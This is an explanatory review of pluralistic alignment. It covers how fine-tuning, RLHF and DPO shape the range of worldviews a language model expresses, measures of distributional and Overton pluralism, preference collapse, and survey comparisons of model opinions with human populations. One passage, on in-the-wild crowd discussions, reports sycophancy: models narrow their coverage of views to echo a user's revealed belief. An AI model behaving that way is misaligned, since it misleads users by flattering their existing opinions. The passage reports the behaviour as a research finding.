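# Representing many worldviews in a language model, and choosing the fine-tuning data for it

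## What it means for a model to represent many worldviews

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it has learned from an enormous body of human writing. That writing contains people's disagreements about subjects such as tax policy, abortion, the existence of God and the causes of wars. When people ask a model about these subjects, whether its answers still reflect the disagreement depends on what its developers do after this initial training. A model can easily end up presenting one outlook as though no other existed. Pluralistic alignment is the field that works on this problem ("alignment" usually means getting a model to behave as people want). Researchers in this field study what range of worldviews one model can represent faithfully and which training data produces that range.

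A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about what the world is like and what matters in it. The psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera's definition, which appears in Integral Leadership Review's *A Summary of "The Psychology of Worldviews"*, includes both "what is and what ought to be". A worldview is therefore broader than an opinion on a policy. Someone's opinion on prison sentences may rest on a belief about whether people can change, and the same belief will also affect their opinions on schools and marriage.

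Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's worldview from its persona, the character it adopts, such as a helpful assistant. They imagine two equally helpful and harmless assistants, one that treats human nature as good and one that treats it as selfish. If a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who behaved unfairly, one assistant may encourage forgiveness and the other caution. A model "believes" something here only in the sense that treating it as a believer helps to predict its behaviour. Representing a worldview is different from holding one. For example, a model can explain Calvinism so well that a Calvinist would recognise it, even if the model's everyday advice isn't Calvinist.

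### From a base model to a fine-tuned one

Developers begin with a base model, which they train only to predict the next word of existing text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the words "Closing the high street to cars would", it may continue as a cycling campaigner would in one sample and as an angry shopkeeper would in the next. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of data.

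Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on questions paired with the answers it should give. Preference optimisation trains it on judgements of which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), its common form, widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model made before this training.

Reinforcement learning needs no written answers. The model writes its own, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model that developers train on human comparisons to predict, as a single number, how much people would like an answer. (Packing many people's judgements into one number can lose minority views.)

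Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces how many numbers any of these methods has to train. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each grid W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, less than half a percent as many. This makes fine-tuning practical for a university group.

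| Stage or method | What one training example holds | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A passage of existing text, such as a news report that begins "The council voted last night to close Mill Road to" | Raises the probability of the word that came next |
| SFT | The question "Should the city close its centre to cars?" with a written answer that gives the case for cleaner air and the case for shopkeepers' deliveries | Raises the probability of that answer, word by word |
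| DPO | The same question with two answers, one giving both cases and one giving only the case for closure, and a mark showing which of them a rater preferred | Widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | The same question and a scorer, but no answer; the model writes perhaps four, which score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 | Makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely |
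| LoRA | Any of the three fine-tuning examples above | The same, while changing only the small added grids |

Companies combine these methods. Meta turned its base model Llama 3.1 70B into a chat model using SFT, DPO, and a step in which a reward model picked the best of several drafts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave both the base and fine-tuned models an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure whether a person sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, while the fine-tuned model scored below that range on all three. Comparing one pair of models cannot identify which step caused the change. But Meta presumably did not intend it, which suggests that fine-tuning can change a model's outlook on matters its developers were not thinking about.

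### Three forms of pluralism

"Representing many worldviews" could mean several things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names three forms, and much of the literature relies on its definitions. The following example illustrates all three, using invented figures from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026). Suppose a city asks whether to expand its car-free streets, and 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is.

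A model has *Overton pluralism* when one response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. Here that means all three positions, with the reasons people give for them. A response fails if it leaves out a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

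*Steerable pluralism* means that the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user asks for it. If a user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model works out what follows for the street plan and sticks to it. How exactly faithfulness can be tested depends on the perspective. A particular ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, but the perspective of a group of people usually allows several. Residents with limited mobility do not all agree about streets, and a model that attributes a single view to them is stereotyping them. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

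*Distributional pluralism* means that the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Asked the same question in a hundred separate conversations, it supports broad expansion about fifty times, exemptions about thirty times and the present arrangement about twenty times. This is useful for piloting a survey on a model before paying human respondents, but it makes little sense for a customer-service assistant. Even in research it has a drawback, because the model will often express a harmful opinion if many people hold it.

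A model can succeed at one of these forms and fail at the others. A model that always lays out all three positions fully meets the Overton standard, but it never gives the single-position answers that a survey collects. If a user makes it choose, it may choose the exemptions every time. A model that matches the 50/30/20 split exactly gives each person who asks once a single position, so one person in five hears only the case for leaving the streets alone. A model may also speak convincingly for cyclists, shopkeepers and wheelchair users on request, but give the same pro-closure answer to everyone who doesn't request a perspective. Sorensen and colleagues expect that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict within a single model.

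Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that fine-tuning increased one of those two forms and reduced the other. They put 434 short questions on controversial topics to the base version of Meta's Llama 2 7B and to its fine-tuned chat version, drew five answers to each question, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model mostly answered "both", and its five answers to a question were much more alike, with average word overlap rising from 0.17 to 0.36. Fine-tuning had therefore put more sides into each answer but made the set of answers less varied. The measure is rough, because "both" means only that an answer presents two sides, and the study did not check those sides against views that people hold. The model is also a small one from 2023.

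Lake and colleagues also found that, with a few well-chosen examples in the prompt and some hints about content, the base model's answers were about as close to the chat model's as different chat models' answers were to one another. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly selects from what a base model can already do. If that holds for worldviews, fine-tuning data teaches a model less than one might think and mainly affects which of the worldviews it can already express appear in its answers. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), reports evidence consistent with this. Base models were easier to steer than instruction-tuned ones and better at matching distributions, but they followed instructions poorly, which makes them hard to use as they are.

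Adapting to a user can also reduce coverage. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke people's free-form answers into separate claims and checked how many of the claims a model's response covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they already think, and it can look much like successful steering.

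### Whose views count

A 50/30/20 split is right or wrong only relative to some group of people. The whole city may divide that way while the residents of the affected streets divide differently. Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of group as a separate decision, and they call the people whose actual views the model is judged against the human reference. They distinguish between a whole population taken together, a country or region that a study compares with others or names to the model, and a subgroup defined by attributes such as age or religion.

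These people are easy to confuse with the ones who supply the training judgements. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that the workers who rank a model's answers provide the "human preferences" in the data, but managers or clients often decide which values the ranking should favour. The workers, managers and clients may all differ from the public the model will serve.

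Wu and Bodhwani gathered 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, all public by 14 October 2026, and found 29 that state both a form of pluralism and a measured human reference. Some test more than one such combination, so the 29 works make 38 entries.

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
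| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

All four entries in the Overton row pool everybody together, and none tests whether a response covers the range of views within a particular country, among Catholics, or among people under thirty. This gap matters because a position that is marginal in a nation can be mainstream in a community, and a response that leaves it out will look complete to most raters. The counts should be read with some care, though. One person coded the survey, and its entry rules are narrow (the Llama 2 comparison by Lake and colleagues falls outside the 29). The zero for steering towards a whole population is also partly a matter of definition, since a request to answer from some perspective often names no population.

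Smaller groups give a more specific target, but survey estimates for them are noisier. If 20% of a subgroup truly favours the present arrangement and a survey reached only 40 of its members, the measured share could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. A model's estimate could therefore differ from the survey figure by ten points and still match the subgroup's true share.

### Measuring the match

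For Overton pluralism the natural measures compare two sets. Write H for the set of views that people really hold and M for the set that the model presents. Then, in the form Wu and Bodhwani give,

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where the bars count the members of a set and M ∩ H is the set of views in both. Suppose people hold five views about the streets and a response presents four, three of which are among the five. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and validity is 3/4 = 0.75. If the model pads the response with ten positions that nobody holds, coverage stays at 0.6 and validity drops to 3/14, or about 0.21. Coverage on its own never penalises padding, so it needs validity beside it.

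The hard part is deciding what counts as one view. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases this on participants' votes. About 1,200 Americans wrote short answers to contested questions and voted on one another's statements, and an algorithm grouped those who voted alike. A response covers a view if that view's group, on average, rates it at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective. On gun control, the study found six views. A response that reflected only the wish for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and one mixed position (about 5%) would cover two of the six, a score of 0.33. If each view is weighted by its share of participants, the same response scores about 0.66. A response that reflected only the majority view would score 0.17 unweighted and 0.61 weighted, so the weighted score penalizes ignoring every minority view much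 less. The eight models in the study had average unweighted scores between 0.35 and 0.41.

Distributional pluralism calls for a distance between two sets of percentages. Write P(y) for the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) for the model's share. The simplest measure is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

If people split 50/30/20 across three answers and the model splits 40/30/30, the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning that 10% of the model's answers would have to change for the two to match. The distance can be small even when the model leaves out an opinion entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 and a model that splits 70/30/0. The distance is again only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer chosen by one person in ten.

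Total variation also ignores how far apart the answers are. Wasserstein distance takes this into account when the answers have an order. If neighbouring answers are one step apart, it is

W(P, Q) = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) is the share of people whose answer is at position k or earlier in the order, and G(k) is the same for the model. Put the street answers in order, from broad expansion through exemptions to no change, and compare two models with the human 50/30/20. One splits 40/40/20, having moved a tenth of its answers by one step. The other splits 40/30/30, having moved a tenth of them by two steps. Both have a total variation distance of 0.1, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.1 and 0.2. The measure suits scales that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", provided one accepts that the steps are equal. It makes little sense for a list of religions.

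Many studies report Jensen–Shannon distance instead. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, A = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(y) log(P(y)/A(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log(Q(y)/A(y)) )

With logarithms to base 2, this distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answer. It is about 0.11 between 50/30/20 and 40/30/30. Sorensen and colleagues used it to compare models with survey respondents. The base version of Llama 2 13B was 0.37 from Americans' answers and the fine-tuned version was 0.53, while Japanese and American respondents were only 0.26 apart. Fine-tuned models in other families were also further from people than their base models on the opinion questions. The one exception was on a personality test, where the fine-tuned GPT-3 model was closer to people than the base model, but Sorensen and colleagues doubted whether the fine-tuned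 model had been made from that base model.

A model can match a population's overall answers while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose answer A. If the model swaps these percentages, it still predicts correctly that 50% of the whole population chooses A, so a single distance measured at that level is zero.

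| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The errors cancel because swapping 80 and 20 doesn't change their average. Anyone who checked only the bottom row would find no errors, but a member of either group who asked for their community's view would mostly get the other group's.

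Steering needs a before-and-after comparison for a similar reason. The measure is the distance between the model's default answers and the group's real answers, minus the distance that remains once the prompt names the group. For example, if 60% of a group choose A and the model chooses A 50% of the time by default, the distance is 0.1. If the model chooses A 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group, the distance grows to 0.3, and the result is −0.2. The model responded strongly to the label and moved in the right direction, but it overshot and produced a caricature that is further from the group than its default was.

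All of these figures also depend on how researchers measure the model's distribution of answers. They can take the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. A result from one method does not establish what the others would show.

### Settled questions

Everything above assumes a question with several reasonable answers, but many questions have only one. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. Each definition combines a test of evidence with a test of popularity, and the two can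 give different results. For example, the evidence that humans descend from earlier species is conclusive, but so many people reject the claim that denying it counts as a reasonable answer by the test of popularity.

Some common beliefs are false, which complicates the question of what a model should represent, because the measures take their targets from what people believe. If H includes every common belief, a biology answer that leaves out creationism loses coverage. A model that matched a nation's distribution would give pupils the wrong answer as often as people in that nation do. Steering causes less trouble. A pupil may want to know what young-earth creationists believe and why, and the model can describe those beliefs accurately without saying anything false about the age of the earth.

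The difference between contested and settled questions complicates the choice of fine-tuning data. Examples that teach a model to give several sides on street closures might also teach it to give several sides on vaccines. That would be false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if its answers had comparable support. Examples that teach it to answer factual questions with one firm reply might lead it to answer the same way about abortion or the existence of God. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a response could state how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of 2024 were poor at this. Whoever builds the data set therefore has to decide which questions are contested before writing the answers.

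## Theory: what is lost when preferences become one score

Even if a developer treats street closures as a contested question, has a perfectly representative group of residents compare answers, and nobody makes a mistake, the trained model may still give the majority's answer almost every time. This follows from the two steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model on the reward model's scores.

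### How 60% becomes 98%

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing this by the probability that B beats A, and taking logarithms, gives the gap between the two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) )

Let A be an answer that argues for closing the streets and B one that argues against. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A reader can work out the 60% from this gap, but not why the raters split that way. The gap is the same whether 60% of raters firmly favour A and 40% firmly favour B, or every rater is torn and picks A six times in ten.

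The second step trains the model to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. E[r(y)] is the model's average score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model would maximize its average score by always giving the top-scoring answer, so even if people split 51/49 between two answers, it would never give the one preferred by the 49%.

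*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a 2026 paper, contains a short derivation of the optimum. At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with a constant λ to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

r(y) − β( ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

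π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

DPO skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum. With only two answers, the result is easiest to read as odds:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

When β is small, the exponent 1/β is large and amplifies the preference for A. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the fine-tuned model gives A 98% of the time. If β is 1, it gives A 60% of the time.

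| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 1, reference model already gives A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A β of 1 preserves the split only if the reference model starts out even, as the last column shows. The same β can also have different effects in different systems, because doubling all the rewards is equivalent to halving β. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far real models amplify a split.

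If raters give their highest scores to an answer that presents several sides, the same arithmetic applies, and training concentrates the model's probability on that answer. Distributional pluralism falls whether the favored answer is one-sided or balanced, but Overton pluralism may rise if it is balanced, which fits what Lake and colleagues saw in Llama 2.

### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

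Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it preference collapse when training nearly eliminates minority preferences. They show that it can happen even when the reward model is exactly right, so better raters would not prevent it. When they drew two responses to the same prompt from Llama 2 7B, the reference model, where training starts, usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. Length may be the cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text grows.

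Their correction removes the reference model from the objective and maximises E[r(y) − ln π(y)]. The −ln π(y) term rewards variety. The same derivation then gives π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), so if people's preferences between two answers split 60/40, the model gives those answers in the same ratio. The proof assumes that the rewards are accurate, that the model can represent any distribution, and that training finds the true optimum.

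In practice, the plain version damaged the writing. On the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure on which natural text scores low) rose to about 2,344, against about 7 for standard training, probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and each keeps a little probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With that change, the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama 2 7B. This divergence measures agreement with a reward model, not with people. The outputs also became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

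*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. The two diagnoses are compatible, because the penalty prevents total collapse but also carries the reference model's leanings into the result. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that an answer receives less reward as it becomes more common.

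### Pooled raters and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the one the majority prefers can lose too. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count when the ratings depend on something missing from its data, such as a rater's income. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the others.

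Suppose 60% of residents rank the street options in the order broad expansion, exemptions, no change, and the other 40% rank them in the order exemptions, no change, broad expansion.

| | Against expansion | Against exemptions | Against no change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Exemptions | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No change | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Exemptions get the highest score, although 60% of residents prefer broad expansion to either alternative. With a low β, the model would generate arguments for exemptions nearly every time.

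The result also depends on which answers the developer included. Without the no-change answer, expansion would have beaten exemptions 60 to 40 with the same raters. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked no change above exemptions, the average for exemptions would drop to 40% and expansion would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and the other 20% each gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, yet users would vote against including the information four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the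 ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Counting intensity is also risky, because it gives the most power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly at random, and a reward function that can take any shape. The last assumption prevents a failure that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses, citing work by Ge and colleagues. When the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

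A single score cannot represent every pattern of opinion. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for A, B and C can reproduce all three results. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if preferences can take any form, such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. Opinions that line up along one scale, such as from more cars to fewer, produce no cycles, so cycles are a greater concern for questions that mix several values.

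### Groups with opposed preferences

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present what they call an impossibility result. Pooled comparisons reflect the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many ratings each group supplied. The fitted reward therefore sits some distance from the one that would suit group u, and they prove a minimum for that distance:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

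Here η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of other groups, and D is an upper bound on the size of the features used to build the reward. A small or unusual group is guaranteed a worse fit. The proof requires separate groups, rewards that are weighted sums of features, and a group distinctive enough to make ε positive.

The term "impossibility" overstates the result, which is a lower bound on a gap. The argument also applies only to prompts that look the same whoever sends them. If the prompt states which perspective the user wants, one reward model can score the same answer high for one user and low for another. Recording the perspective behind each rating can therefore preserve steerable pluralism, but it does not help with the default answer.

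Their experiment shows this mechanism in a reward model. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal, the reward model agreed 70% of the time with the group that would later be the minority. Agreement fell to 49% when the majority was twice as large as the minority and to 42% when it was ten times as large, so the reward model favoured the answer the minority had rejected more often than the one it had chosen.

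Chakraborty and colleagues propose grouping raters by their choices, fitting a reward to each group, and training the model to improve the result for the worst-off group. This protects minorities but does not reproduce the split of opinion. If two groups want exactly opposite answers equally strongly, the best policy under this rule gives each answer half the time, even when one group is nine times as large.

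### Several scores, or the whole distribution

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of raters who prefer A. For the street question, one function with weight 0.6 would favour closure and another with weight 0.4 would oppose it. A separate model is trained with each function. The system can then show answers from all the models, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. These three options correspond to the three forms of pluralism.

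Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward functions matched raters' splits better than any single function that only picks a winner. That is a fairly weak baseline, because a single Bradley–Terry score, read as a probability, can also represent a 60/40 split. The split is lost only in the training that follows.

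The method needs several raters for each pair but discards their identities, which matters particularly for worldviews. If 60% favour street closures and 60% favour shorter prison sentences, the two majorities could be the same people or could share only a third of their members. The vote shares are identical either way, so a calibrated reward function may combine opinions that hardly anyone holds together. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true groups cannot be recovered from such data. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each rater would preserve some of the connections between that rater's opinions.

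Another reply is to train on the distribution of answers directly. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, −Σ P(y) ln Q(y), where P is the share of each answer in the data and Q is the model's share. If each question has one answer in the data, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time. But if the data contain the street question ten times, with six answers for closure (A) and four against (B), the loss is −0.6 ln Q(A) − 0.4 ln Q(B). This is lowest, at 0.67, when the model also splits 60/40, and rises to 1.58 when it splits 98/2.

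In general, cross-entropy is lowest only when Q matches P, because it equals a fixed amount plus KL(P‖Q), which is zero in that case and positive otherwise. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies this to answers several words long and gives extra weight to the first piece of text because it influences the rest.

The direction of the divergence matters for small minorities. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains on KL(Q‖P) instead, which is also zero at a perfect match. In the earlier example of a 70/20/10 group and a 70/30/0 model, KL(Q‖P) is only 0.12, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite because the model gives the third answer zero probability. Cross-entropy is therefore safer for keeping rare views. Both losses, like any method that matches a population, suit only contested questions.

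Later training can undo the match. If supervised fine-tuning produces a 60/40 model and a preference step with β at 0.1 follows, using the same raters, the model ends up at about 99/1. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, address that step. The developer states a target share for each perspective, and training maximises reward while keeping the model's shares near the target. They prove that the resulting share of each perspective is proportional to

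(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 as the target counts for more. If ordinary training gives 98/2 and the target is 60/40, an α of 0.5 yields about 90/10 and an α of 0.9 about 68/32. Within each perspective, training still favours the better-written answers. The theorem leaves open what the target should be, and someone has to choose it with a particular human reference in mind.

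*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that developers repeatedly retrain on selected samples of their own output. If each selection uses a reward drawn from a fixed mixture, and selecting for one view does not also promote another, the views can survive in roughly the mixture's proportions.

### Views missing from the data

All these remedies use only answers and judgements that someone has already collected. In the RLHF formula, the reference probability multiplies everything else, so an answer that starts with zero probability keeps it whatever its reward. The target of Dierking and colleagues doesn't help, because it also multiplies a share of zero. Under cross-entropy, a view with no examples has P(y) = 0, and the loss is lowest when the model never expresses it. Using several reward functions doesn't help either if every pair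 they learn from came from a model that never expressed the view.

A language model seldom gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very low probability has much the same effect. Suppose the model argues for leaving the streets alone once in 1,000 answers, and a developer draws two answers to each of 100 street questions. The raters have only about an 18% chance of seeing that argument at all, so the developer has to find more varied answers before the rating starts.

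Missing raters cause the same problem. If 20% of residents want no change but only 5% of raters do, counting each of those raters four times and everyone else 0.84 times restores the right share. In a pool of 200, ten people then represent a fifth of the city. If the pool contains none of them, weighting can't restore their share. The model may still be able to describe their view on request, using what it learned from its original training text, but nobody who holds that view will have checked the description.

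## Questionnaires put to models: which views come out and how stable they are

The theory predicts that preference training can narrow a model's answers, but not which views will remain. To find out, researchers mostly give models surveys that people have already taken, so they can compare the models' answers with human ones. They show the model a question with lettered options, perhaps from "(A) Agree strongly" to "(D) Disagree strongly", and record its answer. The method they use to record the answer heavily affects the result.

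### Three ways to read an answer

One way to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is to read the *option probabilities*. The researcher takes the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D as the start of its reply and rescales them to add up to 100%, ignoring all other openings. Suppose A has a probability of 30%, B has 10%, and the other 60% goes to openings such as "As an AI". Rescaling gives 75% for A and 25% for B, although the model would usually have chosen neither.

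*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model could reply only with a letter, the counts would approach the probabilities it gives each option. But models usually write sentences, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cite evidence that the most likely first letter often differs from the answer a model gives in text. A variant that takes less compute asks for thirty answers in one reply.

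Researchers can also ask the model to *state percentages*, for example that 40% of Americans would choose A. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed that these methods can give very different results. They told models a biased coin's chance of landing heads and asked them to simulate flips. The models came close to that chance when they stated a percentage or wrote out thirty flips, but their probabilities for a single flip were badly off.

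The methods disagree because a stated percentage is a factual claim about a group of people, which need not match the probabilities that produce the model's own answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer as people from 66 countries and regions. Entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across the options, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the option probabilities. On 37% of questions, the two methods disagreed about which answer was most likely.

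Stated percentages usually score better against real surveys, partly because they are spread more evenly across the options. When the prompt named no country, one of these models matched Mongolia second most closely of the 66 places, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so a model that gives every option a similar percentage will resemble them even if it has learned nothing about Mongolia.

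### Whose answers the models resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made the first large comparison of this kind. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They took the probabilities that nine models assigned to the answer options and scored their similarity to the human answers from 0 to 1, using a measure based on Wasserstein distance. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change.

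Fine-tuning on human feedback made the match worse, especially for conservatives. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal Americans, whereas the fine-tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with the conservatives and 0.71 with the liberals. The fine-tuned model also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, but it expressed conservative views on religion, so a single left–right label would describe its views poorly. All nine models matched Mormons, widowed people and people over 65 poorly.

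Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about morals, religion and politics. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages.

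The model was also far more certain than any population. When the survey asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In contrast, 83% of Russians and 49% of Turks chose it, as did 41% of Americans, whose answers were similar to the model's overall.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that newer models still lean towards the West, including some from Chinese companies. In June 2026 The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models*, 2026). Most of the models favoured self-expression over economic and physical security, but their answers differed considerably. On the scale from traditional to secular values, DeepSeek's R1 landed next to OpenAI's GPT-4o and far from DeepSeek's own V4 Flash, which suggests that a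 model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers.

Models also differ when they write for users instead of answering questionnaires. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined how six models handled writing tasks on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral favoured similar propositions, GPT hedged more often, and Grok differed from the others. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 while the other five averaged +0.83, where positive scores mean support. The language of the prompt also affects the views expressed, though *Clash of Languages* (2026) found no language with a fixed political lean across topics.

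### Surveys of whole worldviews

Most of these questions concern policies and social values. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models from six companies two surveys about the beliefs underlying such views. One was the 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, which has norms from 5,171 people. The other had 42 questions covering 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, free will, truth and the purpose of life. Each model took each survey ten times, answering one question at a time without access to its earlier answers.

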